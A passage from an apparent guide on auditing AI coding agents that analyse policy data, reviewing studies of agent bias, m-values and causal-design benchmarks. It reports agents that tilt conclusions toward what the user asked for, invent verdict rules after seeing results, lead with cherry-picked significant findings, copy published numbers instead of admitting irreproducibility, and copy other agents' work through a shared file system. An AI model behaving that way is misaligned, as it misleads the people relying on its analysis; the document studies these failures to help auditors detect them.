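| Estimates that significantly favour the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that conclude in its favour | 10% | 90% | 15% | 25% |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its conclusions reversed. Under the neutral request, it quoted a rule from its plan in half of its conclusions, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, but it did so in only two of 20 when asked for a particular result. Twelve of those 20 plans contained no rule for reaching a verdict, and in at least ten of those twelve runs Claude Code found in favour of the hypothesis. Giving the agents a belief about immigration without asking for a result had much less effect.

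Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lay in interpretation rather than estimation, but the first row of the table counts every estimate an agent produced. An agent could calculate fifty estimates and lead with the most favourable one, and selecting its evidence this way would barely change that row. An audit therefore needs to compare the headline estimates as well as the verdicts.

Background material can also reveal the expected answer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) included ten results that nobody could reproduce from the available files. Claude Code and Codex correctly identified all ten as irreproducible. When the researchers added the published papers to the files, accuracy fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they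 could not reproduce it.

### Running the same data under opposite requests

Allen and Peterson recommend checking whether a conclusion holds under neutral, confirmatory and disconfirmatory versions of a question. An auditor can do this for a policy memo if she has the data and the AI system that analysed it.

She first writes down the estimand, such as the change in monthly attacks in twelve curfew districts during the first year, and a rule for turning an estimate into a conclusion. Every request includes both, so that a model cannot reach a different answer by changing the question. She then writes three versions of the request, which ask the system to find the effect, to show that the curfew reduced attacks, or to show that it did not. Each run starts in a new session with the same files and no access to earlier results or a published answer. The following invented results illustrate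 ten runs of each request.

| Request | Average estimate | Average standard error | Runs concluding that the curfew reduced attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the effect | −0.6 | 0.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Show a reduction | −1.6 | 0.5 | 9 of 10 |
| Show no reduction | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 of 10 |

The average estimates under the two opposite requests differ by 1.4 attacks a month, nearly three times the standard error. If estimates under the same request typically vary by 0.5 from run to run, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10) = 0.22, so random variation between runs cannot explain a difference of 1.4. The auditor should report the difference in attacks a month, because dividing it by the neutral estimate would repeat the flaw in Allen and Peterson's stability measure.

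Next she compares the code to find the choice that caused the difference. Perhaps the runs prompted to show a reduction left out two border districts. She then has to decide whether there is a good reason, independent of the result, to exclude them. If the estimates agree but the conclusions differ, she can discard the written conclusions and apply her rule to the estimate.

The neutral answer is a reference point, and it may be wrong. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code random data on 100 invented people and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When he questioned the result, it corrected for about 25 tests and withdrew the claim. A new session then reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). That result would survive the same correction (25 × 0.0001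 = 0.0025), even though the data were random. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that how to interpret a shift towards the user's opinion depends on whether the opinion and the model's first answer were correct.

A hostile request can also produce a wrong answer. Balani and Panda gave an unnamed model summaries of results, varied the instructions, and collected 480 responses. When they told the model to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, 97% of its reports on a genuine effect wrongly treated the effect as doubtful, compared with none under the neutral instruction. The AI judge that scored the responses applied its categories inconsistently, marking nearly all of these hostile reports both as having changed the conclusion and as having changed only the tone. Still, an auditor should not reject a finding just because a model told to attack it calls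 it doubtful.

When the summary described a result that a confounder explained, none of the 120 responses got the conclusion wrong under any instruction. This offers limited reassurance, because the summary already showed that the effect had failed a check for the confounder, and in most observational data nobody has measured the confounder that matters. An agent that had only the invented country's monthly attacks and repression could report +3.0 under all three requests, which would be consistent but have the wrong sign.

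### Selecting for significance in newer models

Comparing responses to opposite requests also fails to detect an agent that favours significant results whatever their direction. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) found this preference in newer models. Posing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, the team asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. In 13 of 20 runs, it led with the same analysis, which linked immigration to lower support. Given a matching anti-immigration request, it chose that analysis in 11 of 20 runs. The political slant made little difference, but the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose the analysis on samples of the data where it looked at least as significant as in the original run.

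They also simulated randomised trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked the models for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. The data contained nine outcomes at two dates. If these were independent, an analyst who tested all 18 would find at least one significant result 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). A rate of 98% would require about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna probably searched through subgroups or specifications as well. The prompt invited exploration and asked for a discussion of the finding's exploratory nature, so some of these reports may have carried suitable warnings, but the p-values were still far too small.

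A model's behaviour on one task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported significant effects in 74% of the datasets with no effects. But when it was given data from a well-known study of New Jersey's minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding, it did not lead with the smallest p-value and showed no sign of selection.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on rerunning the agent. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6-Luna chose an analysis with p = 0.025. They drew random subsamples of the restaurants in the data, ran the agent's code on each and separated those with a p-value of 0.025 or less from the rest. New copies of the agent then analysed the subsamples from scratch. They chose the original analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. With these two rates as a and b, the correction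 is

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b) = 0.043.

If the agent had ignored the results when choosing its analysis, a and b would be equal and the p-value would not change. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected p-value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding is no longer clearly significant at the 5% level. In the simulated trials without effects, the correction reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 5%.

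The correction took 3,000 reruns in the minimum wage study, and it needs data with many independent units, so it would not work for a comparison of seven Pakistani districts. It also misses real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the simulated programme a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, the corrected test detected an effect in about half the datasets, while a test of employment chosen in advance did so in 79%. An office that can choose the outcome, period and controls before the agent opens the data will usually do better than one that corrects for the agent's search afterwards.

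## AI analysts with opposite beliefs and the same data

Analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data even when nobody has asked them for a particular answer. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), by Nate Breznau and colleagues, is a many-analyst study, in which independent teams answer one question with the same data. Its 161 researchers, in 73 teams, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, such as help for the unemployed. Some teams reported large negative effects and others large positive ones. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results, and more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

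Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the experiment and reached a different conclusion about the role of beliefs. Before seeing the data, the participating researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The average estimate was +0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. Adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, size and experience increased the gap to 0.085 (standard error 0.031).

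Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis did not detect this because it controlled for the teams' choices of statistical model. If researchers who oppose immigration get negative estimates by choosing particular models, controlling for those choices hides the influence of their politics. Controlling for the size of militant groups can hide the effect of repression in the same way.

The reported effect of ideology depends on a few teams. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. Once they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. There is good evidence that competent teams disagree, but much weaker evidence that they disagree because of their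 politics.

### One hundred models and one report

Experimenters can randomly assign political beliefs to AI agents, which they can't do with human researchers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, the same survey data with one of two personas, each a short description of the scientist it should act as. One described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wanted the laws relaxed and believed that immigration might even strengthen that support. Both personas included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither included a request for a particular result.

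Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds of ten, looking at the results after each round, and then picked one model to report. With 20 agents per persona, the average effect reported by the pro-immigration agents was 0.020 higher. This means they estimated a change in support two percentage points higher for each one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Miao and colleagues put the gap among human teams at 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it.

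The same thing happened with three other questions. Agents with a favourable view of coffee reported better health effects than agents with an unfavourable view. Agents that believed that social media affects teenagers' mental health, or that gut bacteria affect body weight, reported larger effects than sceptical agents.

The 72% figure is less reliable than the gap between the agents. Miao and colleagues classified a human team as anti-immigration if it had expected the hypothesis to be true, but a researcher can welcome immigration and still expect it to weaken support for welfare. The human and agent gaps may also be in different units. One human estimate is −0.35, which on the agents' scale would mean that one extra percentage point of immigrants cuts support by 35 points, an implausibly large effect. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh,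 Gilardi and colleagues, uses the same human results and describes them as standardised, which would put them on a different scale from the agents' estimates.

Z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) avoid this problem because they have no units. On that measure, the gap was −5.7 between the agents and −0.6 between the human teams. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that agents showed somewhat less bias than people or about nine times as much.

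Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes. The two groups of agents still reported effects that differed by 0.008 on average (p = 0.000001), which is 40% of the gap in the real data. Since the shuffled data contained no real effect, the agents must have been choosing chance results that fit their personas. The gap is larger in the real data, possibly because different measures of immigration are related to attitudes in different ways, which gives an agent more to choose from.

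### Exploring and choosing

Miao and colleagues logged every model the agents tried, so they could see where the bias entered. The two personas got almost identical results in the first round. The gap then widened from round to round as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when each agent chose what to report. The invented figures below show how to separate the two stages.

| Average estimate | Anti-immigration agents | Pro-immigration agents | Gap |
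|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0 |
| Round 10 | −0.007 | +0.004 | 0.011 |
| Reported models | −0.012 | +0.008 | 0.020 |

Here exploration accounts for 0.011 of the final gap and selection for the other 0.009. An auditor with one agent's log can detect selection by comparing the reported estimate with the 99 others in the log. Biased exploration is harder to detect because it shifts those 99 estimates too. The auditor would need logs from other agents to find out what this agent never tried.

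Much of the exploration concerned how to measure immigration. Models that used the stock of immigrants (their share of the population) mostly gave negative estimates, while models that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents. Both measures are defensible, but they have different estimands. A large settled immigrant population and a sudden rise in arrivals could affect public opinion differently, so two agents with opposite answers might both be right. This can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues required every agent to use the stock and the same measure of support.

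The agents also judged similar evidence by different standards. Two of them found small negative associations in simple regressions. The anti-immigration agent treated these as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent objected that countries differ in other ways and decided to compare each country with itself over time. The objection is sound, but an agent that raises it only against unwelcome results will still produce a biased report. Across the full set of models, adjusting for permanent differences between countries made negative estimates more likely, so the objection did not reliably lead to the answer the pro-immigration persona favoured.

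### What the reviewers approved

Most of the reported analyses passed review. An AI reviewer, Codex running on GPT-5.4, found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 (86%). Miao and colleagues then gave 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three per analysis, and a majority approved 31 (78%). The pass rate was similar for opposing personas, so worse work by one side does not explain the disagreement.

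The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses. This agreement is weak evidence that the AI reviewer can identify flawed analyses. If it also passed 86% of this sample, and its verdicts were unrelated to the human verdicts, it would still match the majority on about 0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 70% of analyses, or 28 of 40.

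A pass also did not mean that an analysis had identified a causal effect. The instructions told reviewers not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of these data would share. One example analysis compares attitudes across 35 countries with different shares of immigrants, adjusting for personal characteristics and survey year. This comparison cannot identify a causal effect, because countries with many immigrants also differ from others in wealth, history and welfare systems. Under those instructions, a reviewer could still reasonably pass it. Reviewers could not detect selective reporting either, because the summaries described only the reported model and not the 99 the agent had set aside.

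### An experiment where belief made little difference

Alizadeh and colleagues tested the same question and found no clear effect of a stated belief. They told Claude Code and Codex that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favoured tougher laws. For each agent, they compared 20 runs with this stated belief to 20 runs without one.

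For Claude Code, 18.7% of estimates were significantly negative without the belief and 18.6% with it. For Codex, the share rose from 23.4% to 26.5%. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the change in Claude Code's verdicts is about −8 to +38 percentage points, so the belief could still have a substantial effect.

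The belief appeared to change some methods. Claude Code included Italy in 95% of its models with the belief and 58% without it. In one run with the belief, it also used an easier test. The matching run without the belief had required four of six separate outcomes to be significant, along with three of ten further checks. The run with the belief required only a significant result for a combined outcome and the same sign on four of the six. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported at p = 0.050.

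The belief had far less effect than the explicit request for supportive results. That request raised the share of runs in which Claude Code gave a favourable verdict from 10% to 90%, but barely changed its estimates. In one run with that request, Claude Code adopted a new rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

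| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration and none stated |
| Reminders of the belief | Before each of ten rounds | None after the opening prompt |
| Plan written before seeing results | No | Yes |
| Models per run | 100 | Chosen by the agent; on average 43 (Claude Code) and 14 (Codex) with the belief |
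| Main comparison | The one model each agent reported | All estimates, and a written verdict |
| AI models | Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 as a check | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

Some of the difference arises because the teams made different comparisons. Analysts given opposite beliefs should differ more than analysts given one belief differ from those given none. An average over every estimate also can't capture selection, which Miao and colleagues found to be a substantial part of the bias.

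The timing of the results probably matters more. Agents in the Miao experiment showed almost no gap in their first round, before they had any results to react to. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a plan before running any analysis and told them not to tune the results, which kept their conditions closer to that first round. On this reading, the experiments agree, and a belief skews an agent's analysis when the agent can see its results and keep searching. The agents did not always keep to their plans, however. Without a stated belief, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as it had planned.

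The reminders are another possible explanation. Miao and colleagues describe their personas as stating only a belief, but every round of instructions began with a reminder for the agent to recall its perspective. The personas also included an instruction to trust one's own judgement about which findings were most credible, which an agent could reasonably take as encouragement to let the belief guide the analysis. Neither team tested the reminders separately, although doing so would be cheap at $1.68 a run.

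A third experiment is closer to the Alizadeh result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets with four AI models, fixing the estimand in advance. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, while asking the models to look for support changed them much more. Gunsilius and colleagues similarly found that a think tank's politics made little difference to which analysis a newer model led with. These results suggest that mentioning a belief once is a fairly minor risk, but the Miao experiment shows that an agent can develop a large bias without being asked for a particular answer.

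Bertran and colleagues also used a stricter audit, in which an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs where the prompt was neutral or stated a belief, and 53% to 57% of runs where the AI analyst was told to seek confirmation. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. An auditor with the transcript can see a search for favourable results, which the summaries in the Miao experiment left out.

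The designers of all these experiments could also search through different setups for the result they want. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the choices of prompt, model and settings multiply. A dozen wordings, three AI models and four randomness settings would give 144 versions of an experiment, and a persona could easily have an effect in only some of them.

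### The m-value

If many defensible analyses exist, a reader needs to know where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. It differs from a p-value, which keeps the analysis the same and considers new data that chance could have produced.

Suppose a memo reports that a curfew reduced attacks by 2.4 a month. An auditor has AI agents produce 1,000 defensible analyses of the same records, and 30 of them show a reduction of 2.4 or more. Then

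m = 30 / 1,000 = 0.03.

This is the one-sided version, which suits a claim whose direction the analyst fixed in advance. For other claims, Miao and colleagues use

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it).

Under that rule, the same 30 analyses give m = 0.06. The two versions fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold, so anyone quoting an m-value in a memo should state which version they used.

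If the 1,000 analyses were independent, the one-sided figure would have a standard error of about 0.005. But each agent produces about 100 related analyses, so the 1,000 might come from only ten agents, and one agent might have produced all 30 extreme ones. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

The Agentic Bootstrap is the procedure for estimating m. A language model writes personas, some for, some against and some neutral on the question. Several agents adopt each persona and log every statistical model they fit, and an AI reviewer removes the analyses with major errors. For immigration and welfare, 60 runs costing about $100 produced over 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed the review.

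Sorting these results from lowest to highest produces a specification curve, a chart showing how the estimate varies with the analyst's choices. Here 71% of the estimates were negative, and the middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. An analyst could therefore defend either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range of 0.040, while the confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average. By this measure, the choice of analysis created nearly three times as much uncertainty as chance did. Part of that range comes from differences in the question being studied, because the set mixes stocks with flows and support for jobs with support for health care. A minister who has already chosen one estimand therefore faces less uncertainty than the full range implies.

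### Human analyses at the edge of the distribution

Miao and colleagues calculated two-sided m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams. If these had been random draws from the agents' distribution, about 45 (5%) would have had an m-value below 0.05, but about 121 (13.5%) did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share below 0.05 was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

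They interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents analyse data differently. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that no agent in the reference set had used. Alizadeh and colleagues, using other agents, found 32 choices that appeared in human models but never in the agents', including the use of several eastern European countries. The human teams also contributed about 21 analyses each to this comparison, so they had not each picked a single favourite out of 100.

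A low m-value can also result from a standard error that is too small. One human analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2 and a two-sided m-value of 0.03. Miao and colleagues describe this as about 3% of the agents' analyses being at least as extreme, but their formula doubles the share, so only about 1.5%, or some 65 analyses that passed review, were as strongly negative. The immigration figures vary only between countries and years, so Z-statistics this large probably come from treating thousands of survey respondents as independent evidence about immigration. The human analysis may have the same fault, in which case its low m-value is only weak evidence of selection.

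### Which analyses belong in the comparison?

An m-value depends on which agents are in the sample. Suppose 2% of analyses by agents sceptical of curfews produce a reduction in attacks at least as large as the reported one, compared with 6% for neutral agents and 16% for agents that favour curfews. With equal numbers of each, the one-sided m-value is 0.08. If the auditor leaves out the agents that favour curfews, it falls to 0.04 for the same data and claim.

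Miao and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the AI system by rebuilding the distribution with Codex. The two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This agreement supports the overall pattern more than any one claim, because few analyses fall below the threshold. If about 13.5% did in each version, roughly a quarter of those below it in one version would not be below it in the other.

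The instructions restrict the sample too. The Miao agents varied their models along seven listed dimensions, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, argue that a fixed list can miss important choices and so understate uncertainty. They cite the Bertran experiment, where about a third of 1,120 recovered choices fell outside the list. Their own method starts from the code. An AI system extracts each decision from the agents' scripts, matches decisions that recur across runs, and groups the alternatives, while a person resolves doubtful cases. This also reveals decisions that an agent made in its code but never mentioned in its report. (Their article attributes the 86% pass rate to Bertran and colleagues, but that figure comes from the Miao experiment. The Bertran auditor passed 67%.)

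Another option is to judge the analysis choices before seeing any results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao have one AI agent list the possible choices for a published study, a second reject the invalid ones, a third run every remaining combination and a fourth check the code. They then calculate the share of valid analyses in which the result keeps its published direction and remains significant. Unlike an m-value, this share gives no extra weight to choices that agents make often.

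Gao and Xiao applied this to ten studies from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars per study. The direction of the effect usually held, but its statistical significance often did not. The share of valid analyses that kept both ranged from 78% for one study's main result to zero for two studies. In three studies, the agents rated the original researchers' headline choice as invalid. These ratings are an AI system's judgements, so an auditor should read the reason for each rejection before relying on the percentages.

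### Agreement by imitation

Agents can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market and asked, among other questions, whether daily trading volume had changed (*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, 2026). The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of about 6% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found a decline of nearly 5%. Both answers were correct because the share price had roughly doubled. The estimates were almost identical within each group, and the choice of measure explained 95% of the variation.

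The choice also depended on the AI model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation and all of those running Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio, both standard statistics. An auditor who samples 1,000 analyses from one model may therefore miss methods that another model would use.

The agents then received written criticism from AI reviewers. Many changed their methods, but in different directions, and the overall spread of estimates barely moved. Next they saw the five highest-rated reports. Four of the five used the same measure of how much trades move prices. Nearly every agent that had used the main alternative switched to that measure, and the spread of estimates on that question fell by 80%. The top reports disagreed on how to measure trading volume. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had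 used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports without considering which measure was better.

An auditor who estimates an m-value should therefore keep the agents apart and not show them the report she is checking. Otherwise their results may cluster around the report's and make it look typical. The isolation also has to be enforced technically, because in trial runs where the agents shared a file system, some found and copied the others' work.

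Isolated agents can still all overlook the same method. All 150 estimated change by fitting a trend line. In the human study that Gao and Xiao used as their model, 58% of teams instead calculated the change from one period to the next, though that study used different data and mostly different questions. An m-value based on these agents would leave out that common human approach.

A shared bias is most serious when it comes from the data. In the invented country where repression prevents attacks, suppose 1,000 agents analyse the records. Of these, 400 control for nothing and estimate that repression adds 3.0 attacks a month. Another 570 control for the official threat assessment and estimate +1.8. Only 30 manage to measure the true threat level, and they get the correct answer of −1.5. The correct analysis then has a one-sided m-value of 0.03 and looks like the product of a biased search,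 while the wrong estimate of +1.8 is the median. If the true threat level is missing from the records, as it usually would be, all 1,000 agents report that repression increases attacks, and an auditor cannot detect the error from any m-value.

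## Can an AI system choose a valid research design?

An analyst can avoid an error that every agent shares only by finding a comparison that identifies the effect, or by recognising that the data contain none. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can do either. Scores vary widely, partly because some tests count a disputed label as an error.

### Naming a design and specifying it

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 causal questions about 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 received the data, a description of the variables and a place to run code. It had to return an estimate with a standard error and, separately, a full specification of the research design.

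A specification passes only if every part matches the reference answer, including the strategy, the estimand, the policy and outcome variables, and details such as the cutoff in a regression discontinuity. The controls must include every necessary confounder and exclude anything the policy affects.

| Design | Strategy correct | Whole design correct | Median error of estimate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
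| Difference-in-differences | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Regression discontinuity | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 44 |
| Controlling for measured confounders | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 40 |
| Instrumental variable | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% | 22 |
| Randomised trial | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 1 |
| All | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% | 174 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the model's main weakness is in the details of research design. The results for difference-in-differences and instrumental variables support this, but the lowest figure in the table, 11.4% for regression discontinuity, mostly reflects a difference in terminology. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model chose the right strategy but labeled the result a "local average treatment effect", while the reference answer was "conditional average treatment effect".

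One of these questions concerned incumbents' advantage in Japanese elections, which the original study measured at the margin between winning and losing. Both labels mean that the estimate applies near the cutoff, and many economists use the model's label. If the benchmark accepted either label, the share of fully correct designs could rise to at most 54% (94 of 174).

### A trial that was no longer random

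The third row shows 40% because GPT-5.3 described 24 observational questions as randomised trials. All 24 used data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), which studied whether specialist home visits improved children's cognitive scores. The model chose the right strategy for the other 16 questions in that row. Without these 24, it would have named the right strategy in 141 of 150 cases, or 94%.

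The IHDP was a randomised trial. Diefenbach, Tanon and colleagues (2024), in *IHDP dataset*, trace the data on 747 patients to a randomised study from the 1980s. The CausalForge software guide also calls the programme a randomised trial, and causal-learn's *Benchmarks* lists the data as "interventional". A model trained on pages like these could easily have learned to treat any IHDP file as data from an experiment.

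That would explain the answer without making it correct. The statistician Jennifer Hill created the benchmark version in 2011 by deleting the treated children whose mothers were not white and simulating new outcomes. After the deletion, the treated and untreated families were no longer alike, so an analyst has to adjust for the differences.

Another explanation, suggested by Sawarni and colleagues, is that the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. Their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Rewording the questions and disguising the dataset in separate tests would show which mattered.

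Treating these data as a trial caused limited error in the estimates, since the median error in that row was the lowest for any observational design. The same mistake would cause larger errors with records of repression. An agent that assumed the invented country had picked its repressive months at random would have no reason to control for threat, and would report that repression adds three attacks a month.

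### A missed instrument

One of the more serious errors involved a study of whether having more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Comparing men who have many sisters with men who have few could mislead, because parents may influence both the number of sisters and the men's attitudes. If traditional parents keep having children until they have a son, their sons will tend to have more sisters and may also grow up with traditional views. Sisters would then appear to make men more traditional even if they had no effect.

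The published study used the sex of each man's next-younger sibling, which is nearly random, as an instrument for his share of sisters, and adjusted for the number of siblings. This design requires that the next-younger sibling have no special influence on a man's attitudes beyond changing his mix of brothers and sisters.

GPT-5.3 identified the right treatment and outcome but supplied no instrument, even though the instrument was in the dataset under the name "closest". The model chose instead to control for measured characteristics and labelled the result an average effect.

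A reader could not find the mistake in the resulting regression table, but could find it by asking why some men have more sisters than others.

### Which errors would mislead a minister?

The table shows the main types of error. Some answers contained more than one.

| Error | Cases | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary controls missing | 42 | The estimate may include the effect of a confounder |
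| "Local" instead of "conditional" effect at a cutoff | 28 | None |
| Observational question called a trial | 24 | Too much confidence in a causal claim |
| Wrong treatment variable | 22 | Possibly an answer about a different policy |
| Control that the policy changes | 10 | Part of the effect may be missing |
| Wrong details for an instrument | 9 | Confounding, if the instrument itself is missing |

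Missing controls are the most worrying errors. The IHDP questions account for less than half of the control errors. In two answers about whether parliamentary quotas for women affect public health spending, the model used no controls at all. The reference design required five, including earlier levels of foreign aid and trade. If donors were already increasing aid to countries that later adopted quotas, and the aid paid for clinics, the estimate would wrongly attribute that spending to the quotas.

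The model's estimates were better than its designs. Of the 174 estimates, 83.3% fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. The model's estimate and the reference estimate were both significant with opposite signs in only two cases (1.15%), so the model rarely reported a clear harm where the reference found a clear benefit, or the reverse.

These figures are less reassuring for a minister who needs to know the size of an effect. If the reference estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, an answer of 0.15 is inside the interval but 50% too high. The model's estimate and the reference estimate also differed in statistical significance in 20.7% of cases, which is often enough to affect what memos recommend.

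The scoring program can also rescale an answer by up to a hundredfold before comparing it with the reference, so that a model does not lose marks for writing 5 instead of 0.05. This is sensible in a test of causal reasoning, but a minister would take the number as written. The reference answers are published analyses or textbook solutions, and an answer that matches a published estimate can still be wrong, as the reanalysis of the wind study of drone strikes showed.

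### From the question to the evidence

*CauSciBench*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, covers choosing a method for a question, estimating the effect and interpreting the result. It has over 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and invented scenarios. One question is about how education affects earnings. The reference method uses living near a four-year college as an instrument, because simply comparing people with more and less schooling would also reflect differences in ability and family background.

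In *CauSciBench*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues found that models often defaulted to an ordinary regression. On published studies, OpenAI's o3 scored 65 out of 100 for choosing the method and GPT-5-mini scored 54. Both identified the outcome about 95% of the time, but o3 identified the right controls only 52% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 55%. GPT-5-mini averaged about 82 for method on both the textbook and the invented questions, so a good score on textbook examples is weak evidence of how well a model will handle real policy data. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

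*InterveneBench* (2026) criticises CauSciBench for supplying the dataset in advance and concentrating on calculation. In practice, analysts often have to decide what evidence to collect. *Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026) tests this by giving agents a limited budget to buy observations and experiments. In 3,802 runs with thirteen models, agents were fairly good at resolving conflicting evidence. Almost all their failures came earlier, in designing the comparison, covering every possible cause or collecting enough data. With a larger budget and better tools, they tested more possible causes but still did not hold the others fixed while testing one.

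Developers can build some checks into the agent. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that chooses a method, tests the method's assumptions against the data, and switches to another if they fail. These tests could catch a weak instrument or groups that were already diverging before a policy began. They could not establish that wind affects terrorism only through drone strikes, because that depends on facts outside the dataset.

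### Familiar traps without a hint

The invented country is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when an analyst splits the data into groups. Simpson's paradox is one of fifteen traps in the CausalPitfalls benchmark, which Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) used to test ten models in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. GPT-4o marked the answers against a list of points, such as naming the confounder and explaining why the overall figure misleads. In a sample of 150 answers, its marks differed from those of three statistics doctoral students by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

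The table gives the percentage of available marks for four traps that matter in research on repression. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score.

| Trap | o4-mini, no code | o4-mini, with code | Ten-model average, no code | Ten-model average, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's paradox | 47 | 76 | 31 | 41 |
| Selection bias | 36 | 48 | 11 | 17 |
| Direction of causation | 41 | 23 | 13 | 16 |
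| Applying an effect to another population | 54 | 69 | 18 | 30 |

All ten models are now old, so the effect of hints on their scores is more informative than the scores themselves. In the easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question, the prompt named the confounder and asked whether the paradox was present. The hardest version asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. Across all fifteen traps, o4-mini's score with code fell from 57% on the easiest questions to 33% on the hardest. A minister is unlikely to include such hints when asking a question. But some of the fall may reflect shorter explanations, because an answer can adjust correctly and still lose marks for not explaining the problem.

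Du and colleagues also tested whether a name could override the data. They gave three models records about a drink that was beneficial in one dataset and harmful in another, and they tested each dataset with the drink named HealthPlus and then UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was right in two of the four cases. An auditor can run a similar check on a policy analysis by renaming "counterterrorism operations" as "policy A" and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

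### When the data cannot answer the question

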